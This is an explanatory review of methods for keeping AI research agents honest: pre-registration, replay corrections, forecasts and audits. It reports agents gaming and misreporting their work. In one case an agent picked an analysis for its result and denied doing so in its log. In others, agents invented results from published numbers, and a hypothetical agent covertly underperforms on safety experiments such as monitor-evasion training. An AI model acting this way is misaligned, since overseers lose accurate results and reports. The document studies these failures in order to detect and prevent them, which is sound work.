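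In one application, GPT-6-Luna received survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries and a request for the most compelling finding about immigration and support for the welfare state. It reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to want the government to support the unemployed (p = 0.0123). According to its log, it had tried six outcomes and chosen this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In the same log, it called the comparison a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". On subsamples of 16 countries, fresh copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable cases and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which gives a λ of 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030. The agent had chosen the analysis based on its result, despite denying this, but the finding was still significant after the correction.

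The subsamples have to look like ordinary data. In early trials, the agents noticed that the sample size no longer matched the codebook and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two, so the team began updating the codebook to match. The team also draws each participant at most once, because an agent might react to duplicates.

On the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays for each finding. With only 99 datasets, the true corrected rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. On the three real studies, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. The team measured the corrected error rate only for GPT-6-Luna. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, no replay used the original analysis. The method cannot produce an estimate in such cases and treats the finding as not significant.

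The correction also misses many real effects. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a pre-specified test of employment detected the effect in 79% of datasets, but the replay test reached significance in 49%. For a rise of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

Gunsilius and colleagues accept that fixing the whole analysis in the instructions would remove the problem. They object that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful, and that people do not typically use agents this way. They consider splitting the data into one part for exploring and another for testing similarly restrictive. Their method lets the agent explore freely and makes the adjustment afterwards.

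That argument is strong when the data come from historical surveys, where nobody can collect more data and the best analysis may not be obvious in advance. It is weaker for experiments on language models, because researchers can usually generate a second dataset. An agent could explore one dataset freely and then run its saved program, unchanged, on a fresh one. GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses detected the smaller employment effect in 68% of new datasets of the same size. This approach would detect more real effects than the replay test did, keep false positives near 5%, and need one extra run of a program instead of hundreds of extra runs of the agent.

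A smaller experiment in the same paper comes close to testing a locked plan. The team gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and a rule for choosing one. Some copies had to report a regression named in advance, whatever the result, and did so in all 200 replays, with a λ of exactly 1. Other copies had to report that regression only if it was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative. They chose the named regression in 198 of 200 favourable cases and 9 of 200 unfavourable ones. This selection raised the corrected p-value from 0.026 to 0.37. Every copy obeyed its rule exactly, although the model had searched almost without limit when left free. However, choosing from a menu is much easier than carrying out a plan with missing data and broken code.

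The replay method assumes that the agent selects in much the same way on small subsamples as on the full data, and that the person writing the instructions does not revise them after seeing results. It also assumes that the agent describes its own analysis truthfully and implements it correctly, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "Trust your agent". People who study whether AI systems deceive their developers have more reason than most to question this last assumption.

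Relying on the agent to correct its own p-values is worse. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and corrected for them, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053. Other copies of the agent, working on parts of the same data, counted from 6 to 194 tests. Each count includes only the tests the agent ran on the data it had, and leaves out the analyses it would have tried on different data. Self-correction can also discard real findings. In 49 simulated trials with a true effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time. The effect remained significant in 30 trials after the agent's own corrections, and in 39 after a correction based on how often the agent selects that analysis.

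### Steady estimates and unreliable verdicts

Agents seem to do better when they have a stated hypothesis to test. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had tested the same hypothesis with the same data. Each agent made 20 separate attempts. In each attempt, it had to write an analysis plan before running anything, cover six named outcomes, follow the plan as written and avoid tuning the results.

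The agents' methods varied widely. Claude ran about 53 regressions per attempt, Codex about 18, and a sample of the human teams about 16. No two regressions from different groups (Claude, Codex or the human teams) matched on all 174 recorded choices, across some 857,000 pairs. The results were nevertheless similar. Most estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero (77% of Claude's, 61% of Codex's and 59% of the human teams'), and each agent concluded in only two or three of its 20 attempts that the data supported the hypothesis. Telling the agents that they believed immigration weakens support for social policy hardly changed the estimates.

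These results do not contradict those of Gunsilius and colleagues, because the tasks were different. An agent asked for a compelling finding must find something to succeed, but one asked to test a named hypothesis can report a null result and still complete the task. The hypothesis-testing task also already contained several fields of a task specification, which may be why the agents behaved better. But nobody randomly assigned the two kinds of instructions within one experiment, and the models also differed.

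The good behaviour did not continue when the instructions changed. Alizadeh and colleagues told new copies to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The share of Claude's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. But Claude concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2 of 20. Codex reached that conclusion in 5 attempts, up from 3.

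Plans that left out a decision rule can explain only a small part of the change, although Alizadeh and colleagues attribute it mainly to them. One such rule was to declare support only if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Claude included a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the ordinary instructions and in 8 of 20 under the slanted ones. None of those 11 attempts ended in support for the hypothesis, but at least 6 of the 8 did. Under the slanted instructions, only two of the 20 conclusions quoted the rule from the plan, compared with ten under the ordinary ones. One attempt introduced a new way of counting after the results were in, and another loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

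A decision rule therefore gives little protection if the agent writes it, interprets it and announces the verdict. Instead, the person who sets the task can write the rule and a short script can apply it to the estimates, so that the agent's prose has no influence on the verdict. A script would also help if agents tend to overlook evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues (2026) found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of the run logs they examined, although the models they tested are now old.

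Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave agents the original data and code from 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 specific results. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93% right, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62%. The team then also gave the agents the published papers, which contained the expected results, and told them to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones. Accuracy in this condition was 94% for Claude Code and 74% for Codex, which gave up on far fewer tasks than before.

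This is weaker evidence of integrity than it looks, because the researchers built nearly all the tasks from results that the original code could reproduce. An agent that ran the code faithfully and an agent that searched for the published number would usually give the same answer and get the same score.

Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Without the paper, both agents did this every time. With the paper and the slanted instructions, Claude did it 70% of the time and Codex 60%. In the other cases, they used numbers from the paper to invent plausible results.

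The instructions were probably not the cause for Claude, because access to the paper alone had already cut its accuracy on the impossible tasks to 63%. Codex's accuracy had fallen only to 90% with the paper, so the instructions seem to have lowered it further. These percentages come from ten tasks with three runs each, and Claude's 63% and 70% differ by only two answers.

The finding matters particularly for the predicted result in the task specification, because a prediction such as a gain of 10 percentage points in the monitoring example gives the agent a number to copy if the experiment breaks down. The author can record the prediction with a timestamp and leave it out of the agent's copy of the specification. The author should also tell the agent in its instructions that "this could not be done" is an acceptable answer.

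### What a reader can detect in the finished paper

Some AI systems carry out a whole research project, from the first idea to the written paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults. They invented a puzzle in which a program must work out the hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. Because the puzzle was new, the systems could not have memorised results for it.

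| Fault | What the two systems did |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Favoured benchmarks with high existing scores, or took the first few on the list |
| Letting test data leak into training | Did not look at the test data, but sometimes created or subsampled datasets without mentioning it in the paper |
| Misusing metrics | Showed no sign of picking flattering metrics, but chose arbitrarily and sometimes replaced the metric the user had specified |
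| Selecting results after the fact | Favoured experiments with good test scores, even when the training or validation results were weak |

The tests had to separate real faults from innocent habits. To test for the first fault, Luo and colleagues had each system choose four benchmarks from 20 versions of the puzzle. They gave the versions random names and shuffled their order so that the system could not choose by reputation. The system saw only the best existing score for each version, and easier versions had higher scores. Both systems tended to choose versions with high scores or versions near the top of the list, but if anything they avoided the benchmarks on which their own methods did well. Poor judgement explains this pattern better than an attempt to look good.

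For the leakage test, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. Random flips can't be predicted, so with 20% of the test labels flipped, a system that scored well above 80% must have seen those labels. Neither system cheated in this way.

The fourth fault is the most serious, and it came from how the developers built the systems. Each system used an internal score to choose which experiments to write up, and that score took test results into account. A better language model would not remove this fault, because the surrounding program would still give it the test results. The person running the experiment can remove it by withholding the test data from the system until the choice of method is final.

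Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model acting as a reviewer could spot the faults. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time about whether a fault was present, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. A stronger model might do better with the logs, but it could not do much better with the paper alone, because a paper that leaves out the discarded experiments gives a reviewer no evidence of the fault.

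Gunsilius and colleagues found the same difficulty more recently. GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed 2,983 of GPT-6-Luna's analyses of the minimum-wage data, without seeing the estimates or p-values, and found no major methodological error in 98.5% of them. Each analysis was defensible, so a reviewer with one report would have had no reason to object, and the bias showed up only when the team compared many runs. GPT-6-Luna was at least twice as likely to choose a given measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result on the subsample being analysed, and up to 12.6 times as likely for some choices.

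A task specification should therefore require the agent to submit its complete logs and code with the report. A reviewer can then compare the number of analyses the agent ran with the number planned, and treat an undeclared change of metric or dataset as a deviation.

### When the agent does not try

Agents produce false positives when they search too hard and false negatives when they make too little effort. The false negatives are harder to notice, because an agent may write the same report for an idea that failed as for one it didn't test properly.

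Suppose a company running a safety experiment asks an agent to train other models to evade monitors, but the agent's own training inclines it to avoid such work. If the agent refuses openly, the team knows it has no result, but if the agent does the work badly without saying so, the team gets a null result that looks like evidence against the idea being tested.

Covert neglect could matter a lot in the earlier example of a change to a training method, where a negative result from the careful test lowered the chance that the change works from 0.3 to 0.08. If the agent secretly neglects three experiments in eight, and a neglected experiment always comes out negative, the test's power falls from 80% to 50% and a negative result lowers the chance only to 0.18. At 0.18 a second, careful test would still be worth running, so a company that treated the first test as careful would give up too early.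 A positive result would be as convincing as before, because neglected experiments never produce one.

A larger sample does not help. The positive control is the field of the specification most likely to reveal the problem. In the monitoring example, it consists of code changes that look harmless but have an admission of sabotage in the accompanying reasoning. If the monitor misses those, the company can learn nothing from the null result.

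An agent that covertly neglects its work might still handle a control carefully if it recognises it as one. The author should therefore mix unlabelled controls in with the other cases and have a script that the agent cannot access do the scoring. Some controls should also be hard, because a partly broken experiment could pass a test in which the monitor has to catch blatant confessions, yet still fail to detect a 10-point gain.

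An agent may fail a control because it made an honest mistake or because it deliberately underperformed. To find out which, the company can give fresh copies of the agent the same specification with every mention of safety removed. If those copies pass the control more often, the mention of safety affected the agent's work, and the company should discard the original null result and repeat the experiment with a different model.

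## Templates and trials of pre-registration for language-model experiments

Psychologists can usually register a study by naming the participants, the measures and the statistical test, but those entries would leave most of a language-model experiment unspecified. The researcher could still change the prompt, the model version, the retry policy, the sampling settings (which control how random the answers are) and the program that turns free text into data. Many experiments also use a judge, a second model that scores the answers, which the researcher could change too. Vaccaro lists about 30 such choices, including some that are easy to miss, such as letting the model think for longer in one condition than in another.

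### How far the choices can move a result

Vaccaro's anchoring simulation crossed nine models from three families with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of the experiment. Each version produced an anchoring index, where 0 means the anchor had no effect and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the models' scores ranged from well below 0 to above 1.

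A researcher with these results could pick three models from different families that all showed human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check. Readers would find that reassuring, although most of the other versions would have given a different result.

A researcher with a fixed question probably has less freedom than the full range suggests. Someone studying anchoring in general would average over the five estimation questions instead of choosing one, and the average would be less extreme. Some of the variation may also reflect real differences among the nine models. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

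### Vaccaro's template

| Field | What the researcher records before collecting data |
|---|---|
| Models and settings | Exact version or checkpoint, access date, sampling settings, token limits, timeouts and retry limits |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including system messages, examples and the source of any retrieved documents |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis |
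| Confirmatory analyses | Main outcome, statistical test and threshold, kept apart from exploratory analyses |
| Judge model | Its version and prompt, and what happens when judges disagree or refuse |
| Exclusions | How to treat malformed, refused or filtered answers |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting in the check, with a promise to report them all |
| Stages | Rules for adjusting the design after a pilot |
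| Sharing | Where to find the raw outputs, data and code |
| Attestation | A statement that data collection has not begun |

The access date matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. The field for stages lets a researcher plan in advance how to adapt the experiment. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher will add 500 tokens of context if the model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, and switch to a reserve set of harder questions if it gets more than 90% right.

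The pilot history relies on people being honest and remembering what they tried. It can be more reliable for research agents, because the company can take it from the agent's logs instead of asking the agent.

Vaccaro answers several objections to pre-registration, including one from Horton and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that a low price makes undisclosed searching for results easier, and points to medical reviews of published studies, which researchers widely endorse registering in advance even though reanalysing old studies is also almost free.

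Others think sharing code is enough, since anyone can rerun the experiment. But rerunning the published version only shows whether it reproduces the published result. Somebody would have to try other prompts and models to find out whether the result depends on the original ones, and Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will. Research agents weaken this objection, because a sceptical colleague can now have one try a hundred other prompts overnight. Sharing code for such checks may be a reasonable substitute for a detailed plan when the experiment is small and internal and the model is still available. It works less well if the provider has withdrawn the model or someone has already acted on the result.

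### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

The attestation is the weakest part of the template. A medical team cannot know how its patients will respond before treating them, but anyone can query a released language model at any time. A researcher or an agent can therefore run the whole experiment, look at the answers and then register the plan. The timestamp would be genuine, but it would not show whether the experiment had already been run.

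Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this:

1. Develop the procedure on current models, with as much trial and error as needed.
2. Register the complete procedure, along with a rule that says which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the release of the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

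Nobody outside the developer can tune a prompt to a model before its release. The eligibility rule for choosing a future model has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, or the researcher could reject an inconvenient model and wait for another. The rule might name the model families and set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. The plan also needs a rule for excluding a model that does not follow the required format. Thomas and colleagues discarded any model with more than 50% invalid answers, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave no usable results on either of their tasks.

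They tested the idea with 20 models from four providers and 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings. Some of the prompts were slanted. One, for example, described polished or generic wording as a possible sign of AI writing. Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c produces a false effect on model m, and 0 if it does not. The measure of success was then

mitigation rate = #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and H(next(m, c), c) = 0} / #{(m, c): H(m, c) = 1 and next(m, c) exists}

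This is the share of false effects that disappear when the same configuration is used with the next model. Both tasks had a known answer, so any effect had to be false.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judged | Whether AI wrote each of 100 reviews from 2020 | On which of two consecutive days a person ate fewer calories, for 100 pairs |
| True answer | AI wrote none of them | The second day is lower about half the time |
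| What counted as a false effect | At least 3% labelled as AI | Second day chosen at least 53% of the time |
| False effects | 23 | 44 |
| Disappeared on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be from about 49% to 97%.

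The food-diary figure is less impressive than it looks because many of the 44 false effects were probably luck, which would not carry over to a new test. A model guessing at random would choose the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Across all 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 24% produced a false effect. Configurations that had misled one model misled the next 27% of the time, so knowing that a configuration had worked once barely helped predict whether it would work again. Thomas and colleagues chose the low 53% threshold to make small shifts visible, and note that an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%.

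The peer-review task gives better evidence that misleading configurations can carry over to the next model. Configurations that had produced a false effect on one model did so on the next 26% of the time, compared with about 12% for all usable combinations. The protocol therefore only partly removes the advantage of searching on the old model, and it works best alongside a proper significance threshold.

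Waiting for a better model without committing to a plan would not achieve the same thing. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false effect. On Grok 4.20, three configurations did so in the food-diary task, so a researcher free to try different configurations could easily have found one.

The protocol held up fairly well against strategic researchers. If they registered the configuration with the strongest false effect, or the one that had worked most often before, at least 60% of the effects still disappeared. At least 50% disappeared when the eligible models came from a single provider, though some of those groups were very small.

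The protocol does not seem to hide real effects. Thomas and colleagues created such effects by resampling the food diaries so that the second day was lower in 55 to 95% of pairs. When an earlier model had detected an effect, the next model detected it about as often as the earlier model did on a second measurement. The wait for an eligible model is also short. For someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been about 10 days.

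A more serious limit for AI safety is that many questions concern a particular model. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know if that model deceives users, and testing its successor would not help. Even for general questions, a null result on the next model is ambiguous, because the original finding may have been an artefact of the prompt or the developer may have trained the behaviour away.

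For a question about one model, the researcher can instead leave the choice of prompts partly to chance. Someone with no stake in the result could write 200 versions of the prompt and register them with a rule that a public lottery draw the following week will select 20. The reported result would be the average over those 20. An agent could test the model on all 200 in advance but could not choose which 20 would count.

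### A complete task specification

In the earlier example, a company was considering a change to its training method that might reduce deceptive answers. The specification below uses the figures from that example, where one unit of value is $10,000, and adds invented details where the example had none.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the training team adopts the new method on 1 March |
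| Hypothesis | The new method lowers the share of deceptive answers, now about 20%, by at least 5 percentage points (the smallest effect of interest) |
| Rival hypothesis | Any extra training of the same length would help as much |
| Baseline | The current method plus ordinary training of the same length |
| Models | Nine training runs per method from one named checkpoint, with random seeds drawn after registration |
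| Questions | 1,000 per trained model, drawn from a larger pool after registration and hidden from the agent until training ends |
| Prompt and sampling | System prompt attached word for word; temperature 1; one answer per question; at most 1,000 tokens |
| Invalid answers | One retry after a technical failure, then drop the question; a refusal counts as deceptive |
| Judge | A named version of another developer's model, with its prompt attached; it does not see which method produced an answer |
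| Pilot history | Ten runs of the current method, whose rates had a standard deviation of 4 points; three judge prompts; no runs of the new method |
| Positive control | Three unlabelled runs of an older method known to lower the rate by 10 points; the experiment is void if the estimated fall is below 4 |
| Stopping rule | Stop after all 21 runs, with no look at the results before then |
| Analysis | A script, attached, compares the average rates of the nine models per method |
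| Predictions (not in the agent's copy) | 0.3 that the method works in real use; 0.3 that it improves the benchmark even if it does not |
| Value and cost | Worth about 0.7 units ($7,000); budget 0.5 units ($5,000) |
| Decision rule | Adopt if the estimated fall is at least 3.4 points; keep the current method if it is below 2.2; otherwise repeat once with new seeds and adopt if the combined fall is at least 2.8 |
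| Shared assumptions | Earlier tests used the same question pool and judge |
| Deviations | The agent logs each one, with a reason, before it sees the results affected |
| What to hand in | All code, logs and failed runs; "this could not be done" is an acceptable report |
| Free exploration | Which kinds of question improve, for up to 20 hours, under a separate heading |

The sample is nine training runs per method, not 9,000 answers. Models trained with different random seeds vary, and asking more questions doesn't average out that variation. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 1.9 points. An agent that treated all the answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.6 points and find significant effects far too often. A reviewer could overlook the choice of sampling unit because it looks technical, which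 is a good reason to specify it in the plan.

The limits in the decision rule come from the same kind of calculation as the three-region rule described earlier, with an added allowance for misleading benchmark gains. Under this rule, the company would adopt about 80% of changes that lower the benchmark rate by 5 points, without needing a repeat, and about 4% of changes with no effect on the benchmark. It would have to repeat the experiment about one time in nine.

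The predicted 0.3 chance of a misleading gain also means that no result on this benchmark can raise the probability that the method works above 0.59. That probability is high enough to justify adopting the method at the original stakes, but it would not be if a mistake meant releasing an unsafe model.

The positive control is fairly demanding. A sound experiment would fail it about 1% of the time, while one in which training had no effect would pass about 7% of the time. The data problem is also smaller than usual because the trained models do not exist when the company registers the plan. The agent could still secretly train a few with spare computing time, so the company should compare its computing bill with the log.

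### Who writes the plan

An agent could draft this specification in a minute, and most people would be tempted to let it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that, in such work, the agent writes code and offers advice while the expert makes the important decisions. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*.

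*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) asked 50 professionals experienced in causal analysis to use an AI agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend expanding or ending it. Each analyst had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, the analyst could measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost, and could weight farms equally or by production. Without the analyst's knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made an honest case for that option.

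The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation, also set by a coin flip, had a smaller effect. It moved the recommendation by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). The cooperative's board had said in advance that the programme needed to raise productivity by roughly 3 to 4%, which gave the analysts something close to a decision rule. The agent's lean made them 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this was not significant either (p = 0.11). Even if the rule did restrain them, it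 applied only at the last step, when earlier choices, such as the measure and the weights, could already have largely determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, describes some limits. The trial used a single task with synthetic data, the analysts were new to farming, and the researchers had told the agent to take sides. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Many analysts may have had no opinion to abandon, since on 39% of the decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

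An agent without an assigned lean would still have preferences, though. KIberblick reports that when the researchers left the agent to itself, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Locking a plan would preserve the agent's preferences, just as it would a person's. If many teams let the same model draft their plans, they will register the same measures and comparisons and then treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

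Keeping AI out of the planning also has a drawback. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese article from IT之家 on the same trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. It would be sensible for a person to write down the decision, the measure, the baseline and the smallest effect of interest before consulting an agent. The agent can then draft the technical fields. For every remaining choice, it should give the best case for each option, as the researchers also suggest.

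### Who checks the work

Software can do much of the comparison between a research agent's experiment and its plan, because the agent's work leaves a record. A script can check that the prompts match the registered text character for character, that the model versions and analysis code are the registered ones, and that the number of logged training runs matches the plan. These checks require no judgement, so the company can run them on every experiment.

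Other checks require reading the full text. A report can include the registered result in a table but lead with something else, or call a 2-point fall "promising" when the rule is to keep the current method. A language model could look for such discrepancies in every report and quote the passages from the plan and the report side by side, so a person could verify each one in seconds.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) gives some reason not to leave the whole audit to AI. In its experiment, 288 researchers formed 103 teams and tried to reproduce published social science findings. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that let ChatGPT lead, but no better than teams without it. Models have since become much better at reproducing known results, but an auditor has to notice things that nobody has pointed out.

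The human checker also needs to understand the work. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports on 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of it. Because the sample was small and participants chose how much to delegate, the study cannot show that delegation caused the errors. Still, the results suggest that a company should judge its checkers by the planted errors they find in reports rather than by how many reports they approve.

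An agent can also cheat by registering fifty slightly different plans, running them all and submitting the one that succeeded, with a report that matches its plan. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted, a registration website, blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that another large registry makes every plan public after a delay. A company could keep a single internal register that agents can add to but not edit, and require a result for every entry.

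### Asking agents to attack the claim

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose focusing on refutation instead. They argue that if an agent can produce supporting analyses with almost no effort, it can produce attempts at refutation just as easily, so a result should count as complete only when it comes with the best attempt to refute it. Reviewers would also use agents to attack a submission's main claim.

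The demonstration used a US health survey. One agent was told to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and another was told to find no correlation. Both had to make defensible choices. The first agent reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

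The two results conflict less than Fa and Culjak suggest. On the same scale, the second agent's estimate is 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found a less precise analysis, which cannot rule out the effect that the first one reported. Choosing such an analysis is one way to manufacture a null result, and a registered equivalence test would have exposed it.

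Fa and Culjak see the existing system POPPER as proof that agents can try to refute claims with statistical discipline. POPPER designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis and converts each p-value into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. One simple conversion is 1/(2√p), which turns p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 into e-values of 5, 2.5 and 1.67. Multiplying the e-values gives the total evidence, which is about 21 in this example. If there is no effect, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, as long as each e-value remains valid given the earlier results. The agent can therefore stop at any point without raising the error rate, so it does not need a fixed stopping rule.

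In the tests that Fa and Culjak cite, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs, in a fraction of the time. Fa and Culjak object that POPPER only reanalyses existing databases. They argue that in biology, an agent that cannot run new experiments mostly produces more plausible stories. This is less of a problem in language-model research, because an agent can often run the decisive experiment itself, such as the comparison with borrowed reasoning in the monitoring example.

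Adversarial experiments also need planning. If an agent runs ten independent checks on a true claim, and each has an 80% chance of supporting it, at least one will fail 89% of the time. An agent rewarded for refuting claims could therefore reject nearly all the true ones, while an agent rewarded when its claim survives can choose ten easy checks. The specification should name a few adversarial experiments in advance, define which results would count against the claim, and assign the work to an agent that gains nothing from either outcome. These experiments extend the rival hypothesis in the plan rather than replace it.

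Logging the search and evaluating the result on held-out data may be enough when the aim is to find the best method rather than to test a claim. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes agents that searched freely for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The system logged every search and then evaluated the winning methods on held-out data. A company looking for the best of several hundred monitor prompts could do the same and register only the final evaluation.

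### How to test the format itself

Neither Vaccaro nor Thomas and colleagues compared agents that had a registered plan with agents that did not. Evidence from people suggests that imposing a plan could backfire. Pörtner, in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, reports on 146 teams that estimated the same causal effect under different constraints. Giving them a shared research design reduced their agreement, partly because some teams made mistakes in following it. Further restrictions on how they prepared the data improved agreement. Agents may follow written instructions more exactly than people do, but giving them the data-preparation code along with the plan is safer.

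A small trial could directly test whether a pre-registered plan reduces false findings. Researchers could simulate 200 datasets like those in which GPT-6-Luna led with a false finding 98% of the time, but with a real effect in half of them. Three fresh copies of the agent would analyse each dataset, and all would be asked for a compelling finding. One would work without a plan, one would have to write and follow its own plan, and one would receive a locked plan written by someone else. The 100 datasets without an effect would be enough to detect a large fall in the rate of false findings. The other 100 would show whether the plan made the agents miss more real effects.

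Companies would learn the most from the copies that wrote their own plans, since that version of the format takes the least work and is the easiest to get wrong. The researchers could also test the decision rule by letting the agents choose between experiments, only some of which could change a stated decision. They should also plant faults that the locked plan does not mention, such as a mislabelled column, and count how often the agent records an amendment instead of quietly working around the problem.

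## Studies that forecast results and rank research proposals

A predicted result in a task specification can show, before the experiment, that people already know the answer. Afterwards, comparing it with the actual result shows whether anyone learned something. Agents can write such predictions in seconds, so it matters how accurate the predictions are and whether the same agents can judge which experiments are worth running.

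The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in 2019 that researchers routinely collect forecasts of a study's results before anyone sees them. A recorded forecast guards against hindsight bias. Forecasts also make null results more interesting, because finding no effect is surprising if experts expected a large one. Researchers who can't test every idea can also use forecasts to choose among them.

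Chan proposes prediction tests for AI models. A developer sees the results of some initial evaluations and must then predict whether the model will succeed at each task in a new set, before running any of those tasks. If the predictions are poor, the developer probably doesn't understand how the model's behaviour carries over to new situations, and a regulator might ask for more testing. Chan acknowledges that the developer could run more evaluations instead of making predictions, and that perhaps nobody can predict such results well.

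What counts as good accuracy on yes-or-no questions depends on how often the answer is yes. Chan treats accuracy close to 50% as a bad sign, but if a model fails 80% of the tasks, someone who knows only that can score 80% by always predicting failure. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, which is a better standard.

### How much a result can teach

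If a forecaster gives an outcome probability p, the uncertainty about it in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An outcome forecast at 95% therefore carries 0.29 bits on average, and one forecast at 50% carries a full bit. But a coin toss also carries a full bit, and it is useless as an experiment. What counts is how far rival hypotheses disagree about the result. If the hypothesis has probability π, and the test has power w and false-positive rate α, the expected information is

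I = H(πw + (1 − π)α) − [πH(w) + (1 − π)H(α)]

The first term is the total uncertainty about the result. The part in brackets is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if we already knew whether the hypothesis was true. Except for the coin toss, the rows in the table are the tests of a training change from the earlier example, with the noise now shown separately.

| Experiment | Chance of a positive result | Total uncertainty (bits) | Noise (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
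|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% power, 5% false positives, prior 0.3 | 28% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| The same test, prior 0.95 | 76% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 80% power, 54% false positives, prior 0.3 | 62% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

The last row shows the agent that searches through many analyses. Its result is harder to predict than the careful test's but provides about a ninth as much information. A company that chose experiments because their results seemed uncertain would therefore favour the worse test.

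A single probability is therefore not enough to screen an experiment. The author should forecast the result twice, once assuming the hypothesis is true and once assuming its rival is. In the monitoring example, if both hypotheses give an 80% chance of a 10-point gain over the monitor that sees only actions, the result provides 0.72 bits of information, but none about which hypothesis is right. The comparison with borrowed reasoning provides about 0.6 bits about which is right, if the two start out equally likely.

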